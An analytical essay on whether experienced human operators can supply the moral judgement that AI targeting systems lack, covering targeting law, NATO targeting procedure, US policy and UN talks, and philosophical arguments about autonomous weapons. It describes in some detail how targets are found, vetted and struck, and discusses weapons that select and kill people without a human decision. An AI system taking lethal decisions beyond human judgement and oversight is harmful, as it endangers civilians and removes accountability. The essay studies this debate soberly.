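# Can experienced human operators make up for the lack of moral judgement in AI systems when the decision is lethal?

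## Moral judgement in a lethal decision and the proposed human remedy

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find and rank possible targets and, with some weapons, to attack them. Automated weapons have existed for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without crew input during the engagement. Such guns shoot at missiles and aircraft, mostly in places with few civilians. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study of the law of targeting, Sari (2026) expects machine learning to extend automated attacks to more kinds of targets in more kinds of places.

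Many people object that AI systems lack moral judgement, the ability to see what matters morally in a particular case and decide accordingly. A common reply is to accept this and leave the decision to kill to an experienced person. Whether that works depends a good deal on what the person has to decide, and when.

### The rules that bind an attacker

The law of war allows soldiers to kill within limits, and three rules set most of the limits on a strike. Distinction confines attacks to combatants and military objectives. Civilians may not be attacked except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality prohibits an attack, even on a lawful target, if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. No treaty sets how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, so somebody has to weigh the two case by case.

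The duty to take precautions requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians where they can, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the verification duty, which also binds states outside the protocol as customary law. Sari breaks this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target legally, and identifying the individual person or object. These tasks must come before any proportionality assessment, because the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives.

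### One strike through the targeting cycle

NATO staff use a cycle to narrow a large pool of candidate targets to a short list of approved ones. Suppose an enemy rocket unit is firing from the outskirts of a city, and a man in a white delivery van keeps appearing near its launch sites.

In Sari's description, the targeting cycle starts with people far senior to anyone who will see the van. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political governing body, decides which sets of targets staff may consider, and the commander adds guidance. If rocket supply is on the list, someone has already made the moral choice to target drivers as well as launchers.

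During discovery, software compares phone records with drone video and flags the van because it has stopped at three launch sites in a week. An analyst then has to ask whether the driver is a combatant. He could be a soldier out of uniform, a civilian who hauls rockets, or a baker whose customers include soldiers. The pattern of stops fits all three. The soldier is a lawful target, and the civilian probably is while he is carrying rockets, but the baker never is.

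Analysts build up the file by establishing who the driver is, where he goes and what the van contributes to the rocket unit. If the file is good enough, the van goes onto a candidate list, and other staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and current. Sari considers this check harder to automate than the search, because judging a source's credibility is hard to reduce to formal rules. Reviewers then ask whether the van is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may fire) allow an attack. Depending on the answers, they put the van on the target list, a restricted list or a no-strike list.

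When planners choose a weapon and estimate its effects, they consider how many civilians are near and whether the attack is worth the harm. The van is parked under a block of flats at night and stops on a market street by day, but each morning it spends twenty minutes on an open road. Counting people is a factual task, but deciding what to do about a doubtful count is not. The commander has to weigh the probable deaths of, say, two passers-by against a few days' interruption in the supply of rockets. If the commander approves, the van goes on a prioritised list and the unit that will carry out the strike receives the order.

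As the last check, the operator controlling the drone must confirm that the van is the one the reviewers approved. On the morning of the strike, a boy climbs into the passenger seat. The planners' estimate did not include him, so the operator and the commander have to weigh the harm again, and the duty of precaution may oblige them to suspend the attack. Suppose the van is also full of rockets for a salvo that afternoon, and a legal adviser thinks the strike is still proportionate. The operator could still wait, hoping the boy soon gets out. The law of war permits the attack but does not require it, and it offers no guidance on whether to hold fire anyway.

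Often there is no time for most of this procedure, which NATO calls deliberate targeting. NATO uses a faster one, dynamic targeting, for targets that staff did not find or select in time for it. Staff apply the same criteria in a compressed and less formal way, following the sequence find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. According to US doctrine, they might not describe such targets in the same detail before the attack. An operator who would otherwise confirm other people's work may therefore have to make much of the moral judgement alone, in minutes.

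### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the person in the loop

The software that flagged the van is a decision-support system. It produces detections, rankings or recommendations, and at least one human decision comes between its output and any use of force. Examples include the Pentagon's Project Maven, which detects and labels objects in drone video and satellite images, and Israel's Habsora, which reportedly cross-checks phone, image and location data to suggest targets. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets itself by matching sensor data against a target profile that people wrote beforehand. The International Committee of the Red Cross points out in its *Advocacy paper* that the weapon's users probably will not know who or what it will strike. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)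 said that drones able to strike on their own had already seen some use in war but had not been widely deployed.

A second distinction concerns the human role. A person in the loop must approve each attack. A person on the loop supervises the weapon and can intervene. Which person counts as "the operator" changes with the arrangement, and so does what that person gets to decide. For the van, the division of labour would look roughly like this:

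| Question | Decision-support system, operator in the loop | Autonomous weapon, operator on the loop | Autonomous weapon, no supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the driver a lawful target? | Analysts and reviewers decide; the operator confirms that this is the right van | The commander approves a profile of suspect vans; the operator can reject a match | The commander approves the profile before launch |
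| How many civilians are near? | Planners estimate; the operator looks again before firing | The commander limits the area and the hours; the operator watches for changes | The commander assumes a figure before launch |
| Is the attack worth the harm? | The commander weighs this van | The commander weighs a typical van; the operator can halt a particular attack | The commander weighs a typical van |
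| Should one hold fire although the attack is lawful? | The van survives unless the operator acts | The van survives only if the operator acts | Nobody can, after launch |

As the bottom row shows, moving an operator from "in" to "on" the loop reverses what happens when the operator hesitates, is distracted or is looking at another screen.

These categories do not determine how much judgement anyone exercises. Sari notes that no existing system automates the whole selection process, but that some decision-support tools may leave the operator little to do except confirm. Autonomous weapons raise a harder problem, on which lawyers disagree. On Sari's reading, the ICRC holds that the user must finish verifying the target before launching the weapon. Sari argues that this is impossible where the weapon itself finds the individual target, because the duty applies to the actual person or object,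 and nobody knows at launch which one that will be. It follows that no human can complete the proportionality assessment at launch either.

The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning but may be an ordinary bus again by the time of the strike. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it therefore asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and to ban those that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

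### What "moral judgement" and "experienced" can mean

People who say that machines lack moral judgement may mean any of three things. The first is the ability to decide correctly whether to fire. In principle, anyone can test a person or a machine for this, provided people agree on the right answers. The second is the ability to handle cases that no rule foresaw. For example, a boy might get into a rocket courier's van for a lift to school. A reviewer who has made no mistakes on ordinary cases might still miss that the boy's presence changes this one.

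In the remaining sense, moral judgement means acting for moral reasons, as someone who can answer for the act. If two operators both let the van go, one because the boy's life counts and the other because the drone is low on fuel, only the first has exercised moral judgement in this sense. She could explain her decision to an inquiry or to the boy's family, and could take the blame had she decided otherwise.

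The three can occur separately, so an operator may repair one deficiency and leave the others unchanged. An officer who signs whatever the software recommends remains answerable for the deaths but does not improve the verdicts. Software that reached better verdicts than the officer would still not be answerable to anyone.

"Experienced" is just as ambiguous. It can refer to years served, even if they were spent in logistics, or to combat seen, training in ethics and the law of war, or practice with the particular system and its typical mistakes. It is not obvious whether a sergeant with three tours of infantry combat who has never used targeting software should review the file on the van, or an analyst with two thousand hours on the software who has never been near a battlefield. The training requirement in US policy on autonomous weapons is mainly about practice with the system. Operators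 and commanders must understand, in realistic conditions, how the weapon's autonomy functions, what it can do and where it fails.

### Three claims inside the remedy

To say that an experienced operator makes up for the machine's lack of moral judgement is to assert three separate things.

The proposed remedy depends on the operator having moral judgement. When shown the boy in the passenger seat, the operator is supposed to recognise that the case has changed and respond well. Experience may not give people this ability, even under ideal working conditions.

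An operator's moral judgement helps only if the operator has the chance to use it. A wise operator with ten seconds and a blurred image is no better placed than a foolish one. The video must be sharp enough to show a second figure in a vehicle's cab, and the operator needs time to look, without forty other files waiting, and the authority to say no.

The proposed remedy assumes that using an operator's moral judgement improves lethal decisions. Operators who overrule the system will sometimes save a civilian and sometimes spare a man on his way to fire rockets at a town. They may also show automation bias, relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Human review helps only if it leads to better decisions, over many cases, than would be made without it.

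All three claims must hold if the aim is better decisions. Someone who cares mostly about answerability could drop the claim about results and still want a human to decide. They would still need the claim about the chance to use judgement, because it is hard to hold people answerable for a choice they had no real opportunity to make.

### How policy relies on the remedy

The best-known official version of the human remedy is in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve them before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

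"Human judgment" covers broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a commander's decision before launch can satisfy the requirement even if nobody controls the weapon manually. US officials deliberately keep "appropriate" flexible. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) gives the example of a counter-drone system under heavy attack, which may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to hit) over a city. The reasoning is sensible enough, but it means the phrase doesn't guarantee that a particular person will make the decision or that it will be made at a particular moment.

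The directive came under pressure in 2026. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on June 5 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. One stated aim, quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what would protect troops and allies if a hasty revision cut testing or curtailed operators' ability to exercise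 judgement. The deadline fell in early September, and Sari, writing no earlier than mid-August, still cites the 2023 version.

On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would put the phrase into law by obliging the Pentagon to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft also adds a second phrase, "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Arms Control Association notes that the older phrase has lacked a clear definition. The committee tried to make it more specific by listing human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, adequate monitoring data for whoever is in control, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. Most of these provisions concern the operator's opportunity to use judgement. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill has no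 legal force unless Congress passes it and the president signs it.

Diplomats have argued over similar words in Geneva, where a group of government experts meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty with 128 member states. In March 2026 more than 70 states supported a binding standard, worded either as "meaningful human control" or as "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The underlying question was whether a person must oversee the moment when the weapon selects and engages a target, or whether the judgement can come earlier. The chair had put this question to delegates at an earlier consultation, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records.

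The experts adopted a consensus report on September 4. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair says the report's elements include a requirement of control and human judgement. However, Russia told the same meeting that each state should choose its own forms of control. Turkey had already said, in another United Nations transcript, that it understood the words to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

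The treaty's review conference ended on November 21, 2026 with a decision to work on rules over the next two years. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the chair said states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument. ABC News described the result more cautiously, as an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The decision left open whether the rules will be legally binding, and because the treaty's members decide by consensus, any one of them can block the final text.

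## The case that machines cannot supply moral judgement

Delegates in Geneva who insist on human judgement assume that a person can bring something to the decision to kill that a machine cannot. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) gave two accounts of what that is in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, and other philosophers have argued over them since.

The three authors were dissatisfied with the usual objections to autonomous weapons. A complaint about poor target recognition no longer holds once engineers improve it, and many complaints would count equally against driverless cars, which few people want to ban. They wanted objections that would apply to any future machine and would have special force when the machine's task is to kill. One of their arguments concerns the ability to judge difficult cases, and the other concerns motives and would apply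 even to a machine that never chose the wrong target. Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro, two other critics of autonomous weapons, start instead from what an attacker owes the person under attack.

### Moral judgement that no list of rules captures

The argument about difficult cases has three steps, as Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots*, sets it out:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
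2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

This is an objection to the weapon only if we add a further premise. Purves and his co-authors draw on just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how people may fight, for the premise that whoever decides to kill in war must be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A more practical premise would also be enough, namely that if no procedure covers every case, a machine that follows one will sooner or later kill somebody it should have spared.

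The philosopher John McDowell gave the classic statement of premise 2 in 1979, when he wrote that however subtle a moral code was, there would be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". In the case of the boy in the rocket courier's van, a programmer might add a rule against firing at any vehicle with a child in it. But the courier might then start bringing his nephew every morning as protection, or the child might turn out to be a fifteen-year-old who loads the launcher, or the van might be ten minutes from delivering rockets meant for a crowded station. Each case seems to call for an exception, and those exceptions will need further exceptions.

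Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that general principles play any part in moral judgement, which he thinks always responds to the particular case. Premise 2 does not require this view. Many philosophers who believe in principles think that people need judgement to apply them. A rule against excessive harm does not specify when harm is excessive, and a second rule explaining the first would also need interpreting. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, notes that Purves and his co-authors find support for this among consequentialists, deontologists and virtue ethicists, so the premise does not depend on one school of ethics.

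*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) explains why the law of war is no easier to program than morality, even though it already consists of written rules. Some rules are so concrete that anyone who understands them knows what to do, but much of the law is more abstract and depends on words like "proportionate", "necessary" and "reasonable". Additional Protocol I, for example, requires forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" against civilian losses, which may restrict them severely or very little depending on how strictly "reasonable" is read. What people call reasonable also varies with the norms of their community. Schieman, of the US Military Academy at West Point, regards this as a hard research problem and leaves open whether engineers can solve it.

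If moral judgement is not a matter of following rules, it might require consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to move back and forth between principles and particular cases until they fit. Purves and his co-authors do not commit to any of these, but they think a programmed machine could have none of them. They cite Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, who argued that no list of discrete instructions could reproduce the tacit knowledge people use when they decide.

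Premise 1 looked safer in 2015 than it does now. Danaher objected at the time that it overlooks machine learning, in which a system finds patterns in a large set of examples. Zac Cogley, in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, makes the same objection at more length. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, learned what makes a position strong without its programmers having to write it down, and it stored what it learned in the structure of its network. Cogley suggests that much human moral judgement works in a similar way. For example, people recoil from cruelty to a puppy without consulting a principle. Cogley also describes how one might train a weapon. People would score the possible actions in battlefield recordings and simulations as morally better or worse, and the network would learn from the scores.

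This objection shows that "codifiable" can mean two things. McDowell and Dancy give reasons to think that nobody could write moral judgement down as a set of principles, whereas the argument depends on the much stronger claim that no computation could reproduce it. A trained network runs on arithmetic, but it contains no list of moral principles that McDowell's awkward cases could refute.

Learning from examples does not guarantee good judgement. If officers score a thousand recorded strikes, the network will learn their blind spots along with their sense of proportion, and the recordings may include nothing like a boy getting a lift to school. A commander also cannot read the network's principles beforehand to see what it would do about the boy. But these are doubts about how well a machine will perform, and researchers can test performance, as they have begun to do with language models.

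Purves and his co-authors anticipated the objection that their argument might prove false. They replied that their claims, if correct, "hold for future iterations of AI into perpetuity". That is true, but it gives no reason to think the claims are correct. Danaher finds it plausible that moral judgement cannot be codified but would not bet a life on it, and adds that claims about what AI can never do have often been wrong.

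Even if this argument is sound, it does not show that machines kill more people wrongly than soldiers do. Purves and his co-authors distinguish three kinds of mistake. An attacker can get the facts wrong, for instance by taking the boy for a sack of flour. An attacker who sees the boy can give his life too little weight, which is a moral mistake. An attacker can also decide correctly to hold fire but react a second too late, which is a practical mistake. Machines might make far fewer factual and practical mistakes. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks a wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a weapon with no moral judgement that picks a wrong target 5% of the time. Over a hundred attacks, the weapon would wrongly kill fifteen fewer people than the soldier.

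The codifiability argument is about the ability to handle cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. It bears on how often machines reach the right verdict overall only to the extent that such cases are common and machines get them wrong. Better cameras would not answer it. If a machine handled unforeseen cases as well as a good officer, the argument would have no practical importance, however the machine worked internally. Purves and his co-authors concede some of this, and their other argument does not depend on the machine making mistakes.

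### Right verdicts for no reason

In outline, the argument about motives runs as follows:

1. Whoever or whatever decides to kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to take some fact as counting in favour of the act.
3. An autonomous weapon has no such states, so it acts for no reasons at all.
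4. Therefore there is a serious moral objection to letting it decide whom to kill, even if it would choose exactly the targets that a perfect human judge would choose.

Madock describes two imaginary soldiers whose cases support premise 1. Racist Soldier fights in a just war and kills only people whom the rules allow him to kill, but he does it out of hatred. Sociopathic Soldier is unmoved by killing, and the reader has to assume that he follows the rules too. Purves and his co-authors expect readers to find it wrong to deploy either man. Racist Soldier is supposed to show that motives matter even when conduct is lawful. Sociopathic Soldier extends the point from bad motives to missing ones, which makes him the closer parallel to a machine.

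The premise also has a long history. Augustine and Aquinas both cared about the state of a soldier's will when he killed. Under the doctrine of double effect, an attacker may sometimes cause harm that he foresees, but he must not aim at it. The doctrine therefore distinguishes a pilot who destroys the van knowing that a passer-by may die from one who hopes for the passer-by's death because it will frighten the neighbourhood, even if the bomb and the casualties are identical.

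This argument depends on the most demanding of the three senses of moral judgement, acting for moral reasons as someone who can answer for the act, so greater accuracy does not answer it. Purves and colleagues accept, however, that the objection could be outweighed if autonomous weapons did significantly better than human soldiers. That leaves open how many lives the weapons would have to save to outweigh their lack of good motives.

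Premise 3 is open to doubt because it rests on the view that beliefs and desires probably require consciousness, which philosophers of mind dispute. Cogley describes a robot with what he calls machine guilt. It would represent having done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and would change its future choices accordingly, without feeling anything. Testing the robot's targeting would not show whether it acted for moral reasons, because that depends on whether having reasons requires conscious experience or only that a system works in a certain way.

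Other critics dispute the argument's inference rather than its claims about the machine's mind. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply in *Res Publica*, holds that the argument is unsound. Two of the philosophers who first made the argument have since conceded a difficulty with it. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins note that a machine unable to act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either, so if most soldiers killed from evil motives, anyone who cared about motives would have to welcome the machines.

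Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to regular troops, who are likely to act for the right reasons, though nobody can guarantee it. Only ideal troops, who could be relied on to act well, would be better in this respect, and even then the weapon might be preferable because it saved lives.

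How far to accept Young's argument depends on how the motives compare. Say a killing done for the right reason scores 1, a killing done for no reason, like the weapon's, scores 0, and a killing done out of hatred scores minus *w*. If a soldier acts for the right reason with probability *p*, and otherwise out of hatred, the average score is *p* − (1 − *p*)*w*. This is above the weapon's 0 only if *p* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). If hatred is exactly as bad as a good motive is good, troops score higher than the weapon when more than half their killings are well motivated. If hatred is nine times as bad, more than 90% must be. Preferring the weapon to troops who will *probably* act well therefore requires believing that killing out of hatred is much worse than killing for no reason.

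The Sociopathic Soldier thought experiment is the obvious problem for Young's ranking, since the soldier also has no hateful motive and people still object to him. But they may object because they worry about what an armed sociopath will do when the rules stop suiting him. Readers are told to assume that he will always obey, but it is still hard to trust him. If that worry explains the unease, the case shows that people want reliable soldiers, and a perfectly reliable machine would not trouble them in the same way.

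Madock tries to reduce the argument to absurdity by imagining a war in which all the human soldiers stay at home, robots fight robots in a zone without civilians, and both sides accept the result. Nobody dies, but the robots still act for no reasons, so the argument seems to imply that a war everyone should prefer is wrong. The example works against a general ban on machines that fight without reasons. It does not work against the narrower claim that reasons matter when someone decides whether a person lives or dies, because nobody makes that decision in Madock's war. Purves and his co-authors appear to have intended the narrower claim, since they wrote of decisions about life and death.

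### What an attacker owes the person attacked

Sparrow's argument starts from Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay "War and Massacre". Nagel held that even in war, hostility must be a response to something about its target. A soldier who shoots a man because he is launching rockets meets this condition, but one who shoots the man's son to make the father stop does not. Sparrow infers that an attacker must have some relation to the target as one person to another and acknowledge whatever makes the target liable to attack. Sparrow argues that nobody has that relation when a weapon selects the target, because in an important sense nobody has decided that this person should die.

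Asaro makes a similar point about law. According to Skerker and colleagues, he thinks morally rich laws are hard to automate because they were written for people to interpret. The right to due process is a right to question whether a rule fits one's circumstances and to appeal to another human being's understanding. A man in a van who is about to be hit by a missile cannot make that appeal, so someone else has to ask on his behalf whether the rule fits.

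C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired US Army colonel who works on military ethics, develops the comparison with a court in The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*. A machine judge might take in far more evidence than a human one, but it could not put itself in the defendant's place and ask what it would have done. Pfaff thinks this exercise can produce reasons for leniency that nobody listed in advance, and that it is what makes room for mercy and compassion. In war, mercy and compassion might lead an operator to hold fire while the boy is in the van, even if the strike is lawful.

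A commander could program some leniency into the weapon, for instance by making it wait ten minutes whenever it detects a child. That rule would save the child just as a soldier's decision to hold fire would. But the commander would have chosen that leniency for a type of case, and the program might not cover the reason for sparing the next person.

Sparrow acknowledges a weak point in his version of the argument. If the weapon is only a tool, it is unclear why it should break the relation between the target and the officer who launched it, any more than a rifle would. If the weapon is a full moral agent, it can itself acknowledge the target. Sparrow therefore also argues that what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on convention, and that widespread revulsion at killer robots suggests people regard their use as disrespectful. Skerker and colleagues consider surveys of public feeling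 relevant but not decisive. If the disrespect depends on convention, it could also fade as people got used to the weapons.

The military analyst Paul Scharre has called the complaint about dignity "almost bizarre", since no tradition of war gives combatants a right to a dignified death. A fighter killed by a bomb will not know whether a person or a program chose him. Pfaff replies that the complaint is about what people owe one another, not how a death feels to the person dying. His reply is fair, because a person can be wronged by something he never learns about, such as a friend's betrayal.

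Accuracy is a bigger problem for this argument than for the argument about reasons. Purves and Jenkins had argued, before they wrote with Skerker, that using a weapon that is very good at sparing civilians could be more respectful than ordinary warfare and would also better protect soldiers who surrender. Sparrow answered that we should not judge whether using a weapon respects its targets only by looking at the people it spares.

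Pfaff ends up closer to Purves and Jenkins. He borrows a principle from the ethicist Arthur Applbaum: if a policy is sometimes to a person's advantage and never to his disadvantage, those who follow it act for his sake. Autonomous weapons could pass this test if they lowered the risk of wrongful death and raised it for nobody. A weapon that halved civilian deaths overall could still fail if it were worse than soldiers at recognising, say, farmers who carry long tools, because the policy would put those farmers at greater risk and could not be said to be for their sake.

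The argument from respect thus relies on more than one sense of moral judgement. Showing mercy in a case that nobody foresaw requires the ability to handle exceptions, and a machine might in principle learn to imitate the results. Recognising the person attacked is part of acting for moral reasons, and greater accuracy does not help a machine do that. The argument also describes human soldiers at their best. Soldiers act out of revenge and panic as well as compassion, and Ronald Arkin, Kevin Jon Heller and other defenders of autonomous weapons start from that fact.

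### Why a missile officer may do what a machine may not

All three arguments might also rule out weapons that people already operate. An officer who launches a missile from a submarine never sees the people it kills. If killing without personal acquaintance is disrespectful, then armed forces have killed disrespectfully for as long as they have had artillery. Critics who find such killing acceptable have to explain why a machine makes it worse.

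Skerker and colleagues try to explain the difference by asking why soldiers may kill each other at all. On their account, soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and in return gain permission to fight. Skerker and colleagues call this unwritten arrangement the martial contract. In their view, people accept it by taking on a soldier's role, much as a visitor to a foreign country accepts that the local police may stop her.

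They also argue that a person can give up a right only to someone capable of having duties, because permission to harm comes with a duty to judge when not to use it. That judgement requires an understanding of what a life is worth. People gain this understanding by knowing that they will die, caring about their own plans, and coming to see that other people value their own lives in the same way. A machine can distinguish a living person from a dead one, but the authors doubt that it could fear death or value its own existence. In this respect, they rank it below a sociopath, who at least values his own life.

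If this argument is right, no soldier has given a machine permission to kill him, and an officer cannot pass on his own permission to one. Similarly, a client who lets an accountant see her financial papers has not entitled the accountant to send them to another firm. On this view, an attack by an autonomous weapon violates a soldier's rights even if the weapon selected him correctly. The argument also applies to civilians, who accept some risk of accidental death only from people who can weigh that risk with proper reluctance. Accepting a given number of civilian deaths is therefore morally different when a machine does it than when an officer does.

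The submarine officer, by contrast, chooses the target, and the missile merely carries out the choice. The officer can also grasp the gravity of killing, even if distance makes it easy not to think about it. Skerker and colleagues require soldiers to have the *capacity* to act for moral reasons, but not to use it on every occasion. This protects their argument from Young's reply, because the argument no longer depends on soldiers having good motives. But it also has the uncomfortable consequence that a soldier who could recognise his enemy's worth but prefers to hate him still has the permission that a scrupulously accurate machine lacks.

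Skerker and colleagues' objection also applies only to machines that are more than simple tools but less than moral agents. Critics put a dilemma to them: a simple weapon is just a tool that a person uses to kill, while a weapon sophisticated enough to follow the law of war must be a moral agent. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple weapons. They reply that a sophisticated weapon could follow the law well, making few mistakes of fact and timing, and still lack the understanding that makes someone a moral agent. A munition that matches radar signals to a stored profile may well count as a simple tool, and its user as the one who kills. Improving the munition until it can tell soldiers from civilians might therefore create a new moral objection to it.

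The theory also depends on the view that soldiers on both sides are equally permitted to kill, which some just war theorists reject because it treats aggressors and defenders alike. The authors set aside the case of conscripts, who did not choose the role. They use the contract mainly to explain why many people find killer robots repugnant, and take no position on whether the objection should prevail if the weapons would save lives. One of the three authors does not share the feeling that being killed by a robot is worse than being killed by a terrorist.

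### How much a human approval restores

If software finds the van and an operator has to approve the strike, someone worried about codifiability will think the approval helps only if the operator judges the case afresh. Checking that the software followed its procedure will not reveal dangers the procedure failed to anticipate. If the file has no field for passengers and the operator sees only the file, the software will not record the boy and the operator will not know he is there. The operator needs a view of the scene that the software has not reduced to its categories. The software can still do the searching, because avoiding a wrongful attack on this van does not require anyone to recheck the thousands it passed over.

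The argument about reasons allows the operator to rely on the machine for more, since the operator must do the moral weighing but can leave much of the fact-finding to the software. Officers have always taken facts from analysts whom they could not check in full. If the software reports that the van stopped at three launch sites, and the operator concludes that killing the driver will stop rockets from hitting a town, the killing has a reason behind it. An operator who approves because the screen shows a score of 92 also has a reason, but it is about the score. Although one could defend this as trust in a reliable adviser, the operator cannot learn from a high score what the driver did, or why that matters enough to kill him.

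Factual and moral judgements are hard to separate in practice. A label such as "hostile courier" describes where a van has been and also implies that it is permissible to kill the driver. An operator who accepts the label as a fact has let the software make part of the moral judgement.

Theorists disagree about how much human involvement is needed to maintain respect for the people attacked. Pfaff thinks that people who decide to kill, or who act on the output of a decision-support system, maintain that respect. He adds that a machine that makes part of the decision comes between the attacker and the person attacked, even if it does not cut the connection. Madock criticises the arguments against autonomous weapons but allows that the criticism could be read as support for always having a human decision-maker behind a lethal attack.

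The martial contract seems to require less of that decision-maker. If capacity is what counts, a bored officer who approves a strike in five seconds can still hold the necessary permission, provided that the officer selects the target. But if the software chose the target and the officer only pressed a button, the officer may not have selected anyone. Approving the strike may not change that, just as an accountant who signs a tax return prepared by another firm has still shown the client's papers to strangers.

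Sparrow's and Asaro's concerns imply a higher standard: someone has to consider this particular driver, with time to see a reason for sparing him and the authority to act on it. A commander who approves a profile of suspect vans before launching an autonomous weapon does not meet this standard, even with excellent reasons for attacking vans of that kind. The commander has not considered the driver the weapon eventually finds, and cannot spare him if he turns out to be the baker.

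## The case that experienced people can supply what the machine lacks

Many soldiers, lawyers and engineers believe that an experienced person, unlike a machine, can give each case the attention that Sparrow and Asaro ask for. So they use the machine to detect objects and calculate probabilities, and leave the person to work out what the people on the screen intend, sometimes hold fire when the law would allow an attack, and answer for the result.

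Supporters of this view disagree about much else. The retired US Air Force general David Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, opposes a ban on autonomous weapons and expects them to make the use of force more ethical in the hands of "experienced operators well versed in the laws of armed conflict". Laura Nolan, a software engineer who campaigns against killer robots, told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that no machine could judge proportionality, because a weapon analysing images cannot assess an attack's military value (Computer Weekly, *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told*). The law lecturer Joanna Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, argues that emotions, often blamed for erratic conduct in war, are indispensable to flexible moral reasoning, and she would confine AI to assisting human decisions.

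### A platoon leader who fired on the wrong place

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) bases his argument for human judgement on a decision of his that went badly. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. One Ranger was shot and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

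Ramos accepts that a machine might have helped that day by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions between them. He objects only to letting a machine decide in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road in a ruined city could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A figure at a window could be hanging out washing or taking aim. Soldiers infer intent from behaviour and context, while software compares pixels with learned patterns. "AI computes; it does not judge," Ramos writes. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude and on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse a sensor.

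The firefight is weak evidence for this conclusion. In the terms of Purves and his co-authors, Ramos made a mistake of fact. Nobody in the platoon undervalued a life, and they would not have fired had they known what was there. Experience, elite training and air support did not prevent the mistake. Ramos was also in much the same position as an operator reviewing software output, because he acted on other people's reports and the reports agreed. The machine-gun team may only have seen the same movement as the snipers, which would not establish who was moving. A targeting program given the same reports might well have fired too, so the case does not favour the machine either. Supporting Ramos's conclusion would require a case in which every input pointed towards firing and a person rightly refused.

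The episode is better evidence about whether people can answer for their decisions. An inquiry could ask Ramos why he trusted the reports, and seventeen years later he is still explaining it in public. The rest of the argument relies on the hypothetical examples of the child and the figure at the window.

A member of the Lords committee, who had recently mistaken a dog for a cat, objected that people misidentify things too. Taniel Yusef, a researcher at Cambridge, replied, "You didn't shoot it." People who are unsure of what they see can usually look again before they do anything irreversible, but Ramos's platoon, exhausted and under threat, did shoot.

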